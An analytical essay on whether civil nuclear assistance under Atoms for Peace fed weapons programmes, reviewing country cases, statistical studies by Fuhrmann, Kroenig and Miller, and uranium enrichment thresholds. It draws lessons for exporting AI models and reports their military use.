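India used a reactor and heavy water from abroad to make the bomb it exploded, but most of the uranium was probably Indian by then. *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) slightly oversimplified when it described India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes.

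Without CIRUS and American designs, India would probably have obtained plutonium for a bomb some years later and at greater cost. It had able physicists, its own uranium and other willing sellers. According to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, India turned down French reactors that came without safeguards in 1963, because the Americans offered a better loan. The Canadian diplomat thought in 1960 that India could at least finish the reactor without this help, although he was also excusing a weak agreement. But India opened its first heavy-water plant only in 1962, and the American designs gave it a proven way to separate plutonium.

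The years India saved through nuclear help might not have changed the date of its 1974 test. India waited nine years after separating plutonium, and the political scientist George Perkovich dates the final go-ahead to September 1972. By then it was waiting more for a political decision than for material. But the help had made that decision easier. When China tested a bomb in 1964, India already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant, so its leaders could move towards a bomb in small steps without committing to a costly new programme.

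### Pakistan, Israel, South Africa and Iran

The other well-known cases involved much more help from outside the American programme, as the table shows. Its last column counts attendances between 1955 and 1965 at three American schools of nuclear engineering, one at Oak Ridge and two at Argonne. The figures come from *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

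| Country | American help | Help from elsewhere | Main source of bomb material | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Heavy water, reprocessing designs | Canadian reactor, British reactor design and fuel | Plutonium from CIRUS | 73 |
| Pakistan | Small research reactor | Stolen centrifuge designs, Chinese assistance | Uranium enriched at Kahuta | About 36 |
| Israel | Small research reactor | French reactor and reprocessing plant, Norwegian heavy water | Plutonium from Dimona | 18 |
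| South Africa | Research reactor and fuel | Some foreign equipment | Uranium enriched at home | 16 |
| Iran | Small research reactor | Centrifuge designs through a Pakistani network | No known bomb | 11 |

**Pakistan** received an American research reactor that started up in 1965 under safeguards. Its leaders decided to seek a bomb in early 1972, after losing a war to India. The chairman of its atomic energy commission had trained at Argonne, and the commission's staff worked on processing uranium and designing a weapon. But the enriched uranium for the bombs depended on Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had studied in Europe and worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. Khan went home in 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers. American training gave Pakistan more experienced engineers, but the stolen designs probably saved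 it many years in enriching enough uranium.

**Israel's** American-supplied reactor, at Soreq, started up in 1960, also under safeguards. It used highly enriched fuel, which contains little uranium-238 and so breeds hardly any plutonium. France had agreed in 1957 to supply a much larger reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, along with an underground reprocessing plant. Israel publicly described Dimona as peaceful but did not put it under IAEA safeguards. Israel had a bomb by 1966 or 1967, depending on the account. The Soreq reactor and American courses gave Israeli scientists useful experience, but the French project did not depend on either, and Israel would almost certainly have built its bomb without them.

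The United States sold **South Africa** a research reactor, SAFARI-1, and highly enriched fuel, partly because South Africa supplied uranium to the American weapons programme. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons, which it began dismantling in 1989. Their uranium came from its own enrichment plant, which was outside safeguards. The weapons are linked to Atoms for Peace mainly through people such as the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, who also ran its enrichment corporation and had trained at Argonne. No one can say how much difference that training made in a country with plenty of uranium and a strong mining and chemical industry.

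**Iran** has operated an American-supplied reactor in Tehran since 1967. It promised peaceful use in a 1957 agreement and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Between 1988 and 1993, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the reactor and separated well under a gram of plutonium without telling the IAEA. The reactor later became more useful as a reason to enrich uranium. In 2010 Iran began enriching to almost 20 per cent, saying that it needed the fuel to keep making medical isotopes. It did need fuel, because the old supply was running out and talks on buying more had failed. But enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran's centrifuge technology came from Khan's network, so Iran could have had it without the American reactor, but it would have lacked its best civil argument for producing 20 per cent uranium.

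### Material, people and cover

Weapons work in these countries drew material, people and cover from civil nuclear help. Material is the easiest to trace. India's plutonium, for example, had to pass through a particular reactor and plant, so investigators could calculate how much India might have made.

Skills are much harder to track. GAO found that several thousand foreigners had received unclassified training at American government facilities, including a few hundred who studied key technologies such as enrichment and reprocessing. It concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much this training had helped weapons programmes, because the data did not exist and trainees' intentions could not be known. The US government also had no system for detecting when a country sent unusually many students into sensitive fields.

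University teachers said that their courses covered only published material. Foreign students could also go elsewhere, since at least 23 other countries offered nuclear training. But engineers who have handled radioactive fuel know things they could not have learned from technical reports, and they can teach them to others. India sent 76 nuclear scientists abroad in 1962 alone, but it was also training scientists at home. *The Atomic Energy Establishment Trombay*, an Indian account of the site, reports that its staff grew from 215 in 1954 to over 800 a few years later, when a training programme was already running. After a while, refusing Indian students would have done little to stop skills from spreading inside India.

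A civil programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment, hire physicists and produce dangerous material, as India's thorium plan and Iran's medical isotopes did. If the government wants to keep the option of building weapons, a genuine civil use helps it more than a false one, because foreign inspectors can confirm the use and still not know what the government will do next.

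### The recipients that did not build bombs

Japan sent 121 people to the three American schools, more than any other country, and has never built a nuclear weapon. Italy, Spain, West Germany and Brazil each sent 40 or more, and none of them has built one. Only five of the 44 countries represented at the first Argonne school later built nuclear weapons: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and France, whose programme was already well advanced.

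Many governments never seriously considered a bomb, and others gave up the idea. Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear-weapons grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that most states weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building a bomb. He credits American and Soviet protection, export controls, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against nuclear weapons. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not, although all four had the industry to try.

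Taiwan came much closer to building a bomb. Canada sold it a 40-megawatt research reactor very similar to India's CIRUS. The reactor started up in 1973, and Taiwanese scientists worked on separating plutonium. The United States made Taiwan stop that work in the late 1970s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist gave the CIA evidence of a weapons effort, it made Taiwan shut down the reactor too. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for arms, protection against China and enriched fuel for its power stations.

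In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France while secretly pursuing nuclear weapons. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened its nuclear financing and raised doubts about the military alliance. South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. O'Mahoney (2020) finds that India's nuclear test had strengthened the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada. The two governments then threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that stayed outside the treaty, including South Korea, Japan and Italy.

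Civil nuclear help could restrain a recipient as well as equip it, because a government with expensive reactors and no fuel of its own had much to lose if its supplier cut it off. But this effect is hard to separate from that of military dependence, which was probably the stronger influence on Taiwan and South Korea. India had nearly the same reactor as Taiwan, but it made its own fuel and had no American alliance to lose. American officials believed in 1972 that pressure on India might even hasten a nuclear test.

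### What developing countries gained

The promised electricity came slowly, and to few of the poorest countries. In August 1961 India's Atomic Energy Commission forecast 3,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1976. In 1976 India had three power reactors with a combined capacity of roughly 600 megawatts, about a fifth of the forecast. Nuclear power still supplies only about 3 per cent of India's electricity, partly because of the country's nuclear weapons. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, the weapons led other countries to largely exclude India from nuclear trade for 34 years, which held back its civil programme.

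South Korea began with a small American research reactor in 1962. It now gets roughly 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and sells reactors abroad. The Philippines borrowed heavily to buy an American power station at Bataan and finished it in the 1980s, but never ran it, because of concerns about safety and corruption. In Africa, only South Africa has a working nuclear power station.

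Between 1956 and 1962 the United States gave 35 countries about $9 million for research reactors and $2.7 million for related equipment, an average of around $330,000 each. Power stations cost far more, and buyers generally had to borrow. By 1979 the US Export-Import Bank had lent $3.3 billion towards 51 foreign nuclear plants and guaranteed another $1.6 billion. Countries too poor to take on such debts could get a research reactor but generally not a power station.

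In *The Wretched Atom* (2021), the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues more broadly that the United States offered poorer countries a vision of abundance while using nuclear technology to gain influence and secure raw materials. The record supports much of this, since American officials privately doubted that their reactors would soon produce competitive electricity. But recipients also made large promises to their own people. India's forecast of 3,000 megawatts came from Indian officials, and Bhabha campaigned for nuclear power even after an American team found in 1959 that nuclear plants would cost more to build than conventional ones.

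Medicine and science did better, partly because they needed much less money. Hospitals could use radioisotopes from local research reactors without a nuclear power station. One four-week American course in handling radioisotopes had trained about 300 foreign scientists from 46 countries, according to *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*. Between 1954 and 1968 the United States also gave 87 technical libraries, each with about 60,000 documents, to 62 countries and five international organisations. In 1960 the AEC reported that many of its former students now led laboratories, universities and nuclear programmes at home. This was the AEC's assessment of its own work, and it did not measure how many patients were treated or crops improved as a result.

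### What case histories leave out

Histories like India's show how civil help can feed a weapons programme, but famous cases are a poor guide to how often it does. Most of Argonne's students came from countries that never built a bomb, though looking only at India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all built one and sent students there, could suggest that training spreads bombs. Training at Argonne alone cannot explain why some countries built bombs and others did not, because both groups sent students there.

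Looking only at countries that built bombs hides the cases in which help led to restraint. Taiwan's reactor was as capable as India's CIRUS reactor, but it appears in far fewer accounts because Taiwan never tested a weapon. India wanted a broad nuclear programme before Canada or the United States offered anything, so some of the apparent effect of CIRUS may be due to that ambition.

A fairer test would compare countries that received help with similar ones that received none. But by the end of 1959, people from 70 countries had trained or were training at American nuclear facilities, which left few countries that had received no help. A useful comparison also has to consider how much help each country received and what kind.

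## Statistical studies of civil nuclear help and weapons programmes

Political scientists have tried to make that comparison, and their conclusions seem contradictory. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) concludes that almost any peaceful nuclear help makes a weapons programme more likely. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) concludes that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or get the bomb. The two studies counted different things as help, and both had very few weapons programmes to study.

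These studies usually start from a table with one row per country per year, called a country-year. Each row records how much nuclear help the country has had, how rich it is, what enemies it faces, and whether it started a weapons programme or built its first bomb that year. The researcher then estimates whether these events are more common where there has been more help, after allowing for the other differences. Miller's table has 6,198 rows but only about 15 programme starts.

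### Fuhrmann's count of agreements

Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help under these agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

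The dissertation behind the article, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), argues that civil help creates a body of trained people and an organisation that employs them, which makes a bomb look more feasible and gives some officials a reason to want one. Nobody can take the knowledge back, so Fuhrmann adds up all the agreements a country has received. He uses a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how each agreement changes the "hazard", the chance that a country without a weapons programme will start one at a given time. The model controls for income, industry, rivalries, recent military disputes, nuclear-armed allies, democracy and trade.

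Each additional agreement raised the hazard by 11 per cent. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year one widely used list gives for the start of its weapons programme. Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase in hazard at 88 per cent, which is eight times 11. But the increases compound in a Cox model, so eight more agreements would raise the hazard by about 130 per cent.

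The number of agreements is only a rough measure of the amount of help, because an agreement to exchange technical information counts as much as one to build a power station. By 2000 Luxembourg had received 63 agreements and Denmark 55, while India had received 39. Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, which all built bombs, are not among the top 30 recipients. Random errors in this measure would tend to hide an effect, so they are unlikely to have created Fuhrmann's result. But the errors may not be random, because industrial countries sign more agreements of every kind and are also better able to start a weapons programme. Fuhrmann's controls for income and industry deal with only part of that problem.

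Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) separates the agreements by type. Miller reports that agreements on nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons, but objects that more than 20 of the signatories never began building a power reactor.

### Kroenig and sensitive help

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor replied to Fuhrmann in 2010, in an exchange published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's statistical work supports a narrower claim than Fuhrmann's, limited to "sensitive" help, which means helping to design or build a weapon, supplying significant quantities of weapon-grade material, or helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

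Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, also studies a different outcome, which is whether a country acquired a weapon, regardless of what it had set out to do. Nine countries did so between 1945 and 2000, and three of them had received sensitive help: China from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from China. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, an earlier version of Kroenig's research counted 12 recipients. On those figures, a quarter of the recipients built a bomb, compared with less than 4 per cent of other countries. In Kroenig's regression, which allows for other causes, sensitive help is still an important determinant of who gets the bomb. Countries above a certain level of industrial development were also more likely to get it.

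Kroenig attributes the effect to the obstacles that help removes. A supplier can provide a design that already works and send technicians who know how to run the plant, which saves the recipient money and years of exposure to foreign pressure. Iraq, working largely alone between 1981 and 1991, tried gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before settling on an electromagnetic method. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

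This is strong evidence against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but it barely tests Atoms for Peace. Some suppliers in Kroenig's data meant to help the recipient get a bomb. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig does not count India as a recipient of sensitive help, although it had bought American designs for its reprocessing plant.

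Fuhrmann tested the narrower explanation by adding Kroenig's measure of sensitive help to the dissertation's model of programme starts. A larger number of ordinary agreements still made a start more likely. Sensitive help also made one more likely in one version of the model, but the result did not hold in others. The two findings are compatible if ordinary help makes governments more willing to begin and sensitive help makes them more able to finish.

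The IAEA also gives its members nuclear help through a technical cooperation programme. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied that programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which Law and Ho cite when they discuss the agency as a model for AI. According to Miller's summary, countries that received the agency's aid on the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Sending help through an international body therefore did not obviously make it safe. But the finding concerns fuel-cycle projects, so it provides little evidence about the agency's work in medicine or farming.

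### Miller and nuclear power

Miller looks at whether a country had a power reactor rather than at agreements, and does not count research reactors. The outcome is the "pursuit" of nuclear weapons, which means going beyond considering a bomb to take an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision, work on an actual weapon or the development of technology with no other use.

From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51 per cent of country-years, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. If there were no real link, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Counting only reactors already in operation reverses the comparison, with rates of 0.17 per cent for countries that had one and 0.25 per cent for those that did not.

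Countries that build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, so Miller uses logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Before allowing for wealth and industry, a reactor in operation or under construction multiplies the yearly odds of starting a weapons programme by about 2.7. After allowing for them, it multiplies the odds by 1.4, while a basic level of industrial capacity multiplies them by 7.24. The effect of nuclear power was not distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 per cent confidence level in any of Miller's nine main models, and the estimate was negative in seven of them.

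A null result can mean either that there is no effect or that there are too few cases to detect one. Miller acknowledges this problem but argues that the estimates would be large and positive if the conventional fear were right. The rate for countries with operating reactors is based on one weapons programme start, Argentina's, in 592 country-years. At the rate for other countries, the expected number would have been about 1.5. If operating reactors doubled the risk, it would have been about three, and chance would still produce one or none roughly a fifth of the time. Miller's data are therefore evidence against a very large effect, but they cannot rule out a doubling.

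The result is also sensitive to one doubtful case, Iran. Miller classes Iran as having a nuclear power programme when it began seeking weapons in the 1980s, although work on its power station had stopped during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the 2.7 falls to about 2.1 and is no longer close to statistical significance.

Even fewer countries have finished a bomb. Of the 17 that pursued one after 1954, seven succeeded: four of the nine with a nuclear power programme (44 per cent) and three of the eight without (37.5 per cent). North Korea is in the second group because it never had a working power programme. Moving it to the first changes the success rates to 50 per cent with nuclear power and 28.5 per cent without. In two other lists of weapons programmes, countries without nuclear power mostly have the higher success rate.

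### Why a power station might hold a country back

Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that politics cancels out much of the advantage. Foreign intelligence services watch reactors closely. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated progress in 14.8 per cent of cases where the country had a power programme and 51.5 per cent where it did not. They overestimated it in 48.1 per cent and 15.2 per cent of cases respectively, so only about a third of the assessments in each group were correct. A power programme seems to have made American analysts more suspicious but not much better informed. That suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had a power programme and 8.9 per cent if they did not.

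Sanctions also hurt a country more if it has nuclear power stations, as Taiwan's dependence on American fuel showed. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Sweden planned in the late 1940s to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of electricity, but it came to depend on American heavy water, and later on the prospect of American enriched fuel. It found that it could not pursue a bomb without wrecking its energy plans. But France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all built bombs while they had nuclear power programmes. In each case, sanctions were absent, short-lived or unlikely to be lifted even if the country ended its weapons programme.

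A research reactor gives a supplier much less leverage than a power station does, because losing a research reactor does little economic damage. Miller suggests this is one reason why cooperation agreements might raise the risk while power programmes do not. In its early years, Atoms for Peace consisted largely of training, information and small reactors, so Fuhrmann's measure is closer to what the United States shared. Miller's article is better evidence about the power stations that some recipients bought later.

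Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery go further and argue that outside help can slow a weapons effort directly. Hymans cites Yugoslavia, where nuclear cooperation gave able scientists contacts abroad and a chance to leave a badly run programme. Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* covers cases in which assistance impeded nuclear programmes. According to Kroenig, Montgomery had argued earlier that imported technology is hard to use without practical knowledge gained through long experience. Libya bought sensitive technology from Khan's network and gave up its programme without having built a bomb.

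Fuhrmann and Kroenig estimate average effects, which can be positive even if help slows some recipients down, so these examples do not refute their findings. The examples do suggest that help is most useful to countries with competent institutions and engineers of their own, which are also the countries most likely to manage without it.

### Did the help come first?

The most serious difficulty is that countries did not receive help at random. A government that asked for reactors because it already wanted a bomb will appear in the data as a recipient that later started a weapons programme, even if the help changed nothing.

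Fuhrmann's research on suppliers shows that this worry is realistic. According to the dissertation, countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, and countries that had legally renounced such weapons were less likely to receive it. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided suppliers, who favoured their allies and countries with which they shared an enemy. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore attract nuclear help and want a bomb for the same reason. Sensitive help raises a similar problem, since *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that strategic rather than economic motives explain it.

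The studies reduce this problem by controlling for rivalries and military disputes, and by looking at help that came before the recorded start of a programme. But leaders can privately want a bomb years before they officially decide to build one, and historians disagree about the decisions too. Fuhrmann used two lists of programme dates. One dates the start of Iraq's programme to 1982 and the other to 1973. France agreed to nuclear cooperation with Iraq in 1974 and Italy did so in 1975, so their help came before the programme on the first list and after it had started on the second. Yugoslavia has two weapons programmes on one list and none on the other. Fuhrmann found a positive effect with both lists, which is reassuring about the dates, but governments may still have wanted a bomb before either recorded start.

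Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If suppliers refuse reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them, the countries that get reactors will look safer than average. Miller found few cases of suppliers refusing power stations for this reason. The United States helped to block a power station in Libya, but Libya had already begun a weapons programme by then.

The usual remedy would be an experiment that gave reactors to some randomly chosen countries and withheld them from others, which Miller notes is thankfully impossible. Controlling for more variables helps only up to a point. Miller leaves membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sensitive assistance out of the main models because a power programme might affect weapons through either of them, and controlling for them would then hide part of the effect. Researchers have also identified more than 30 supposedly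 significant predictors of proliferation, about twice the number of weapons programme starts in Miller's data. With so many candidates and so few events, some of those predictors probably appear significant only by chance.

### A doubled risk, worked through

Suppose, as an illustration with round numbers, that a country without nuclear help has a 0.3 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and that help doubles this to 0.6 per cent. The chance of going 30 years without starting one is 0.997 to the power of 30, or about 91 per cent, without help, and 0.994 to the power of 30, or about 83 per cent, with it. Help therefore raises the chance of starting a programme over 30 years from about 9 to about 17 per cent.

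The table applies these rates to 70 countries, roughly the number that had sent people to train at American nuclear facilities by the end of 1959. The middle row uses the odds ratio of 1.4 that Miller found after controlling for wealth and industry.

| Yearly chance of starting | Chance over 30 years | Expected starts among 70 countries | Countries that never start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per cent (no help) | 9 per cent | 6 | 64 |
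| 0.42 per cent (odds multiplied by 1.4) | 12 per cent | 8 | 62 |
| 0.6 per cent (risk doubled) | 17 per cent | 12 | 58 |

Even with a doubled risk, 58 of the 70 countries never start a weapons programme. The long list of recipients that never started one is therefore compatible with a large effect, and examples such as Japan and Italy do not refute Fuhrmann. But a supplier deciding whether to train one country's engineers would still be right to expect that no weapons programme would result.

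The effect looks more serious for the world as a whole. Doubling the risk adds five or six weapons programmes. If about 40 per cent of them succeed, as in Miller's data, roughly two more countries would get nuclear weapons, compared with the nine that have them today. A policy can be safe in most individual cases and still have a bad result overall, particularly if one new nuclear state gives its neighbours a reason to seek weapons too.

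The example assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that help causes all of the increase. If half the apparent effect arises because governments that already want weapons seek help, the true yearly risk with help is 0.45 per cent and the 30-year risk is about 13 per cent.

### A technology without a bomb test

These studies depend on knowing whether a country has a bomb and roughly when it got one. The date can be hard to establish. Pakistan completed its first weapon in 1987 according to one list and in 1990 according to Kroenig, and tested one only in 1998. But nobody doubts that it went from having no bomb to having one. AI has no comparable threshold. A recipient's military might use a supplied model for translation, then for planning, then for finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, with no single date on which civil use ended.

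Researchers could count other events, such as confirmed diversions of chips or cyberattacks traced to a supplied model. There might be hundreds of these, which would ease the shortage of cases. But the count would depend on how well misuse was monitored. Hosted access could easily look more dangerous than downloaded weights because its misuse is easier to find. American intelligence on nuclear programmes had a related bias, since analysts were more inclined to see progress where they could observe a power station.

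A comparison group would also be hard to find. Fuhrmann could compare countries that had many nuclear agreements with countries that had few, but a country that receives no official AI help may still have much of what a recipient has, because it can use open-weight models. AI help changes quickly, too. A research reactor was much the same kind of assistance in 1960 and 1970, whereas a model that was harmless to share one year may have a far more capable successor the next.

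Estimates from the nuclear studies, such as an 11 per cent increase per agreement, therefore cannot be applied to a shipment of chips or a licence to use a model. The reasons behind the results may still apply: general training can matter even when nobody transfers a weapon, and a recipient that depends on continued supply is easier to restrain.

The closest nuclear counterpart to AI capability may be latency, the capacity to make a bomb without having made one. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities but never acquired nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear power programmes. The number of nuclear-armed states therefore greatly understates how far civil nuclear technology spread the capacity to make a bomb. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, estimates that about two dozen countries still keep some of this capacity as a hedge.

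Most of those countries stopped there, and the time and effort still needed to build a weapon gave other governments a chance to notice and object. A state that already runs a highly capable AI model may need only to decide to use it harmfully, so the restraint shown by most nuclear recipients is weak evidence about what AI recipients would do.

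## Where civil use ends and military use begins, in nuclear technology and in AI

Physicists can calculate how far a civil nuclear programme is from having bomb material because they can measure the weight and enrichment level of its uranium. AI has no comparable material to measure, so a supplier that wants its AI exports to stay civil has to draw the line using other criteria, such as the computing power behind a model, the model's abilities, the buyer's identity or the terms of the contract.

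### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Enrichment plants separate the two kinds of uranium atom by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The number of units depends on how enriched the starting material, the product and the waste are, not on the type of machine. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, a level often cited as ideal for bombs, takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and 202 SWU.

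By the time uranium has been enriched to 5 per cent for reactor fuel, the plant has done 71 per cent of the separation work needed to reach 93 per cent, and the original 232 kilograms have shrunk to 19.7. The rest takes only another 58 separative work units (SWU), because so little material is left to sort.

Iran came very close to having weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 93 per cent. Before the American strikes of June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to leaked IAEA figures. Holdren puts uranium at that level 97 per cent of the way to 93 per cent. Enriching the whole stock to 93 per cent would have taken about 1,500 separative work units (SWU). Iran's plants could do at least 60,000 SWU a year, so in theory they needed about nine days to produce enough for 11 to 14 weapons. Iran could also have skipped this step, since a simple bomb designed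 for 93 per cent uranium would still explode with about a quarter of the force if it used 60 per cent uranium.

### How officials drew the line at 20 per cent

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use and that AI has none. They say that enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. But research reactors ran on weapon-grade uranium for decades, and India had a real civil plan for its plutonium. Röhrlich argues that such thresholds result from political, legal and technical negotiation, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

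In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser trace the 20 per cent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission. American policy required exported fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but the phrase had no official definition. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos advised that 10 per cent enriched uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad considered it safe in any quantity.

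Research reactors work better on richer fuel, however, so Hafstad recommended allowing up to 20 per cent and limiting how much each country could hold. The limit came from a formula for the least uranium that could produce a one-kiloton explosion:

M = 2 / C^1.7

Here M is the weight of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction that is uranium-235. At 20 per cent enrichment the formula gives 31 kilograms, and at 93 per cent it gives 2.3. Hafstad thought making a bomb from the 31 kilograms would "require the utmost ingenuity", but did not rule it out.

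The weight limit soon failed because one common type of American-supplied reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms in its core, so a single reactor and its used fuel could exceed the limit. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20 per cent limit on exports and began selling weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tons by 1978. The 20 per cent figure remained as a definition, but without the weight limit that Hafstad had relied on to make it safe.

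In a 1977 cable about IAEA inspections, the State Department proposed moving the line so that all uranium enriched to 10 per cent or more would fall in the higher-risk category, though it was prepared to accept 20 per cent. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, told the commissioners of the US nuclear regulator that the cable had been sent without the regulator's approval. The regulator's staff preferred 20 per cent, which was the figure in American domestic rules and is still the one the IAEA uses.

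The argument has since reopened over a new kind of fuel for small reactors. Many designs would use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, which counts as low-enriched. In 2024 five specialists argued in the journal *Science* that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could be used to make practical weapons as powerful as those dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, disputed the article in an open letter. Holdren, writing in 2026, still calls a bomb made with uranium enriched to 20 per cent possible in theory but hardly practical, because it would need so much of the material.

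Both sides asked for an official evaluation, according to the NNSA, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies.

### What a "significant quantity" means

The IAEA also had to decide how much missing material should worry its inspectors. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 for highly enriched uranium and 75 for low-enriched uranium. Both uranium figures count only the uranium-235. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these amounts allow for losses in manufacturing and are not the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4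 kilograms for plutonium.

The same three values appear in the American cable of 1977. Shea and Smith reported that no formal study lay behind the cable's criteria. The regulator's staff also thought the 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium looked too small next to the 25 for highly enriched uranium, because low-enriched uranium cannot explode in any amount. But Holdren's figures suggest that the 75 kilograms is too large. At 5 per cent enrichment, 1,500 kilograms of reactor fuel cont​ains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and a country with an enrichment plant could turn that fuel into about 76 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, enough for three implosion weapons. The amount of low-enriched uranium that matters therefore depends on whether its owner can enrich it further.

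Cost is another reason the values have not changed. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved its figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds. Even so, everyone in these disputes accepts the same measurements, so inspectors can agree that a particular fuel rod contains uranium enriched to 15 per cent even if their governments disagree about whether that is dangerous.

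### The same AI models in offices and air strikes

Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, writes software and answers everyday questions for civilian customers. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command also used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform. The system that includes Claude suggests targets, tracks logistics and summarises intelligence from the field, according to *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* (Oninvest).

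Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, notes that exactly how Central Command used Claude is not public. Maven also contains much besides Claude, so outsiders cannot tell how much Claude contributed.

Most American military use of such models is far more ordinary. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok. ChatGPT's uses there include planning, policy, logistics and administration (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff can also use it to fill in travel forms, and OpenAI mentions drafting contracts and compliance checklists.

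Chinese military units want to use their own country's models for the same range of tasks. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of procurement documents from the past three years. In August 2025 one unit asked for a single system, based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek built into a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack". Other requests covered propaganda and the command of groups of unmanned vehicles.

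A procurement notice is evidence of what a unit wanted, but the system it bought may have worked badly. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some Chinese military researchers worry about unstable output, including overly aggressive choices of target. It also reports that a leading designer of Chinese fighter aircraft uses DeepSeek for aeronautical research, while police forces mostly use it to draft documents.

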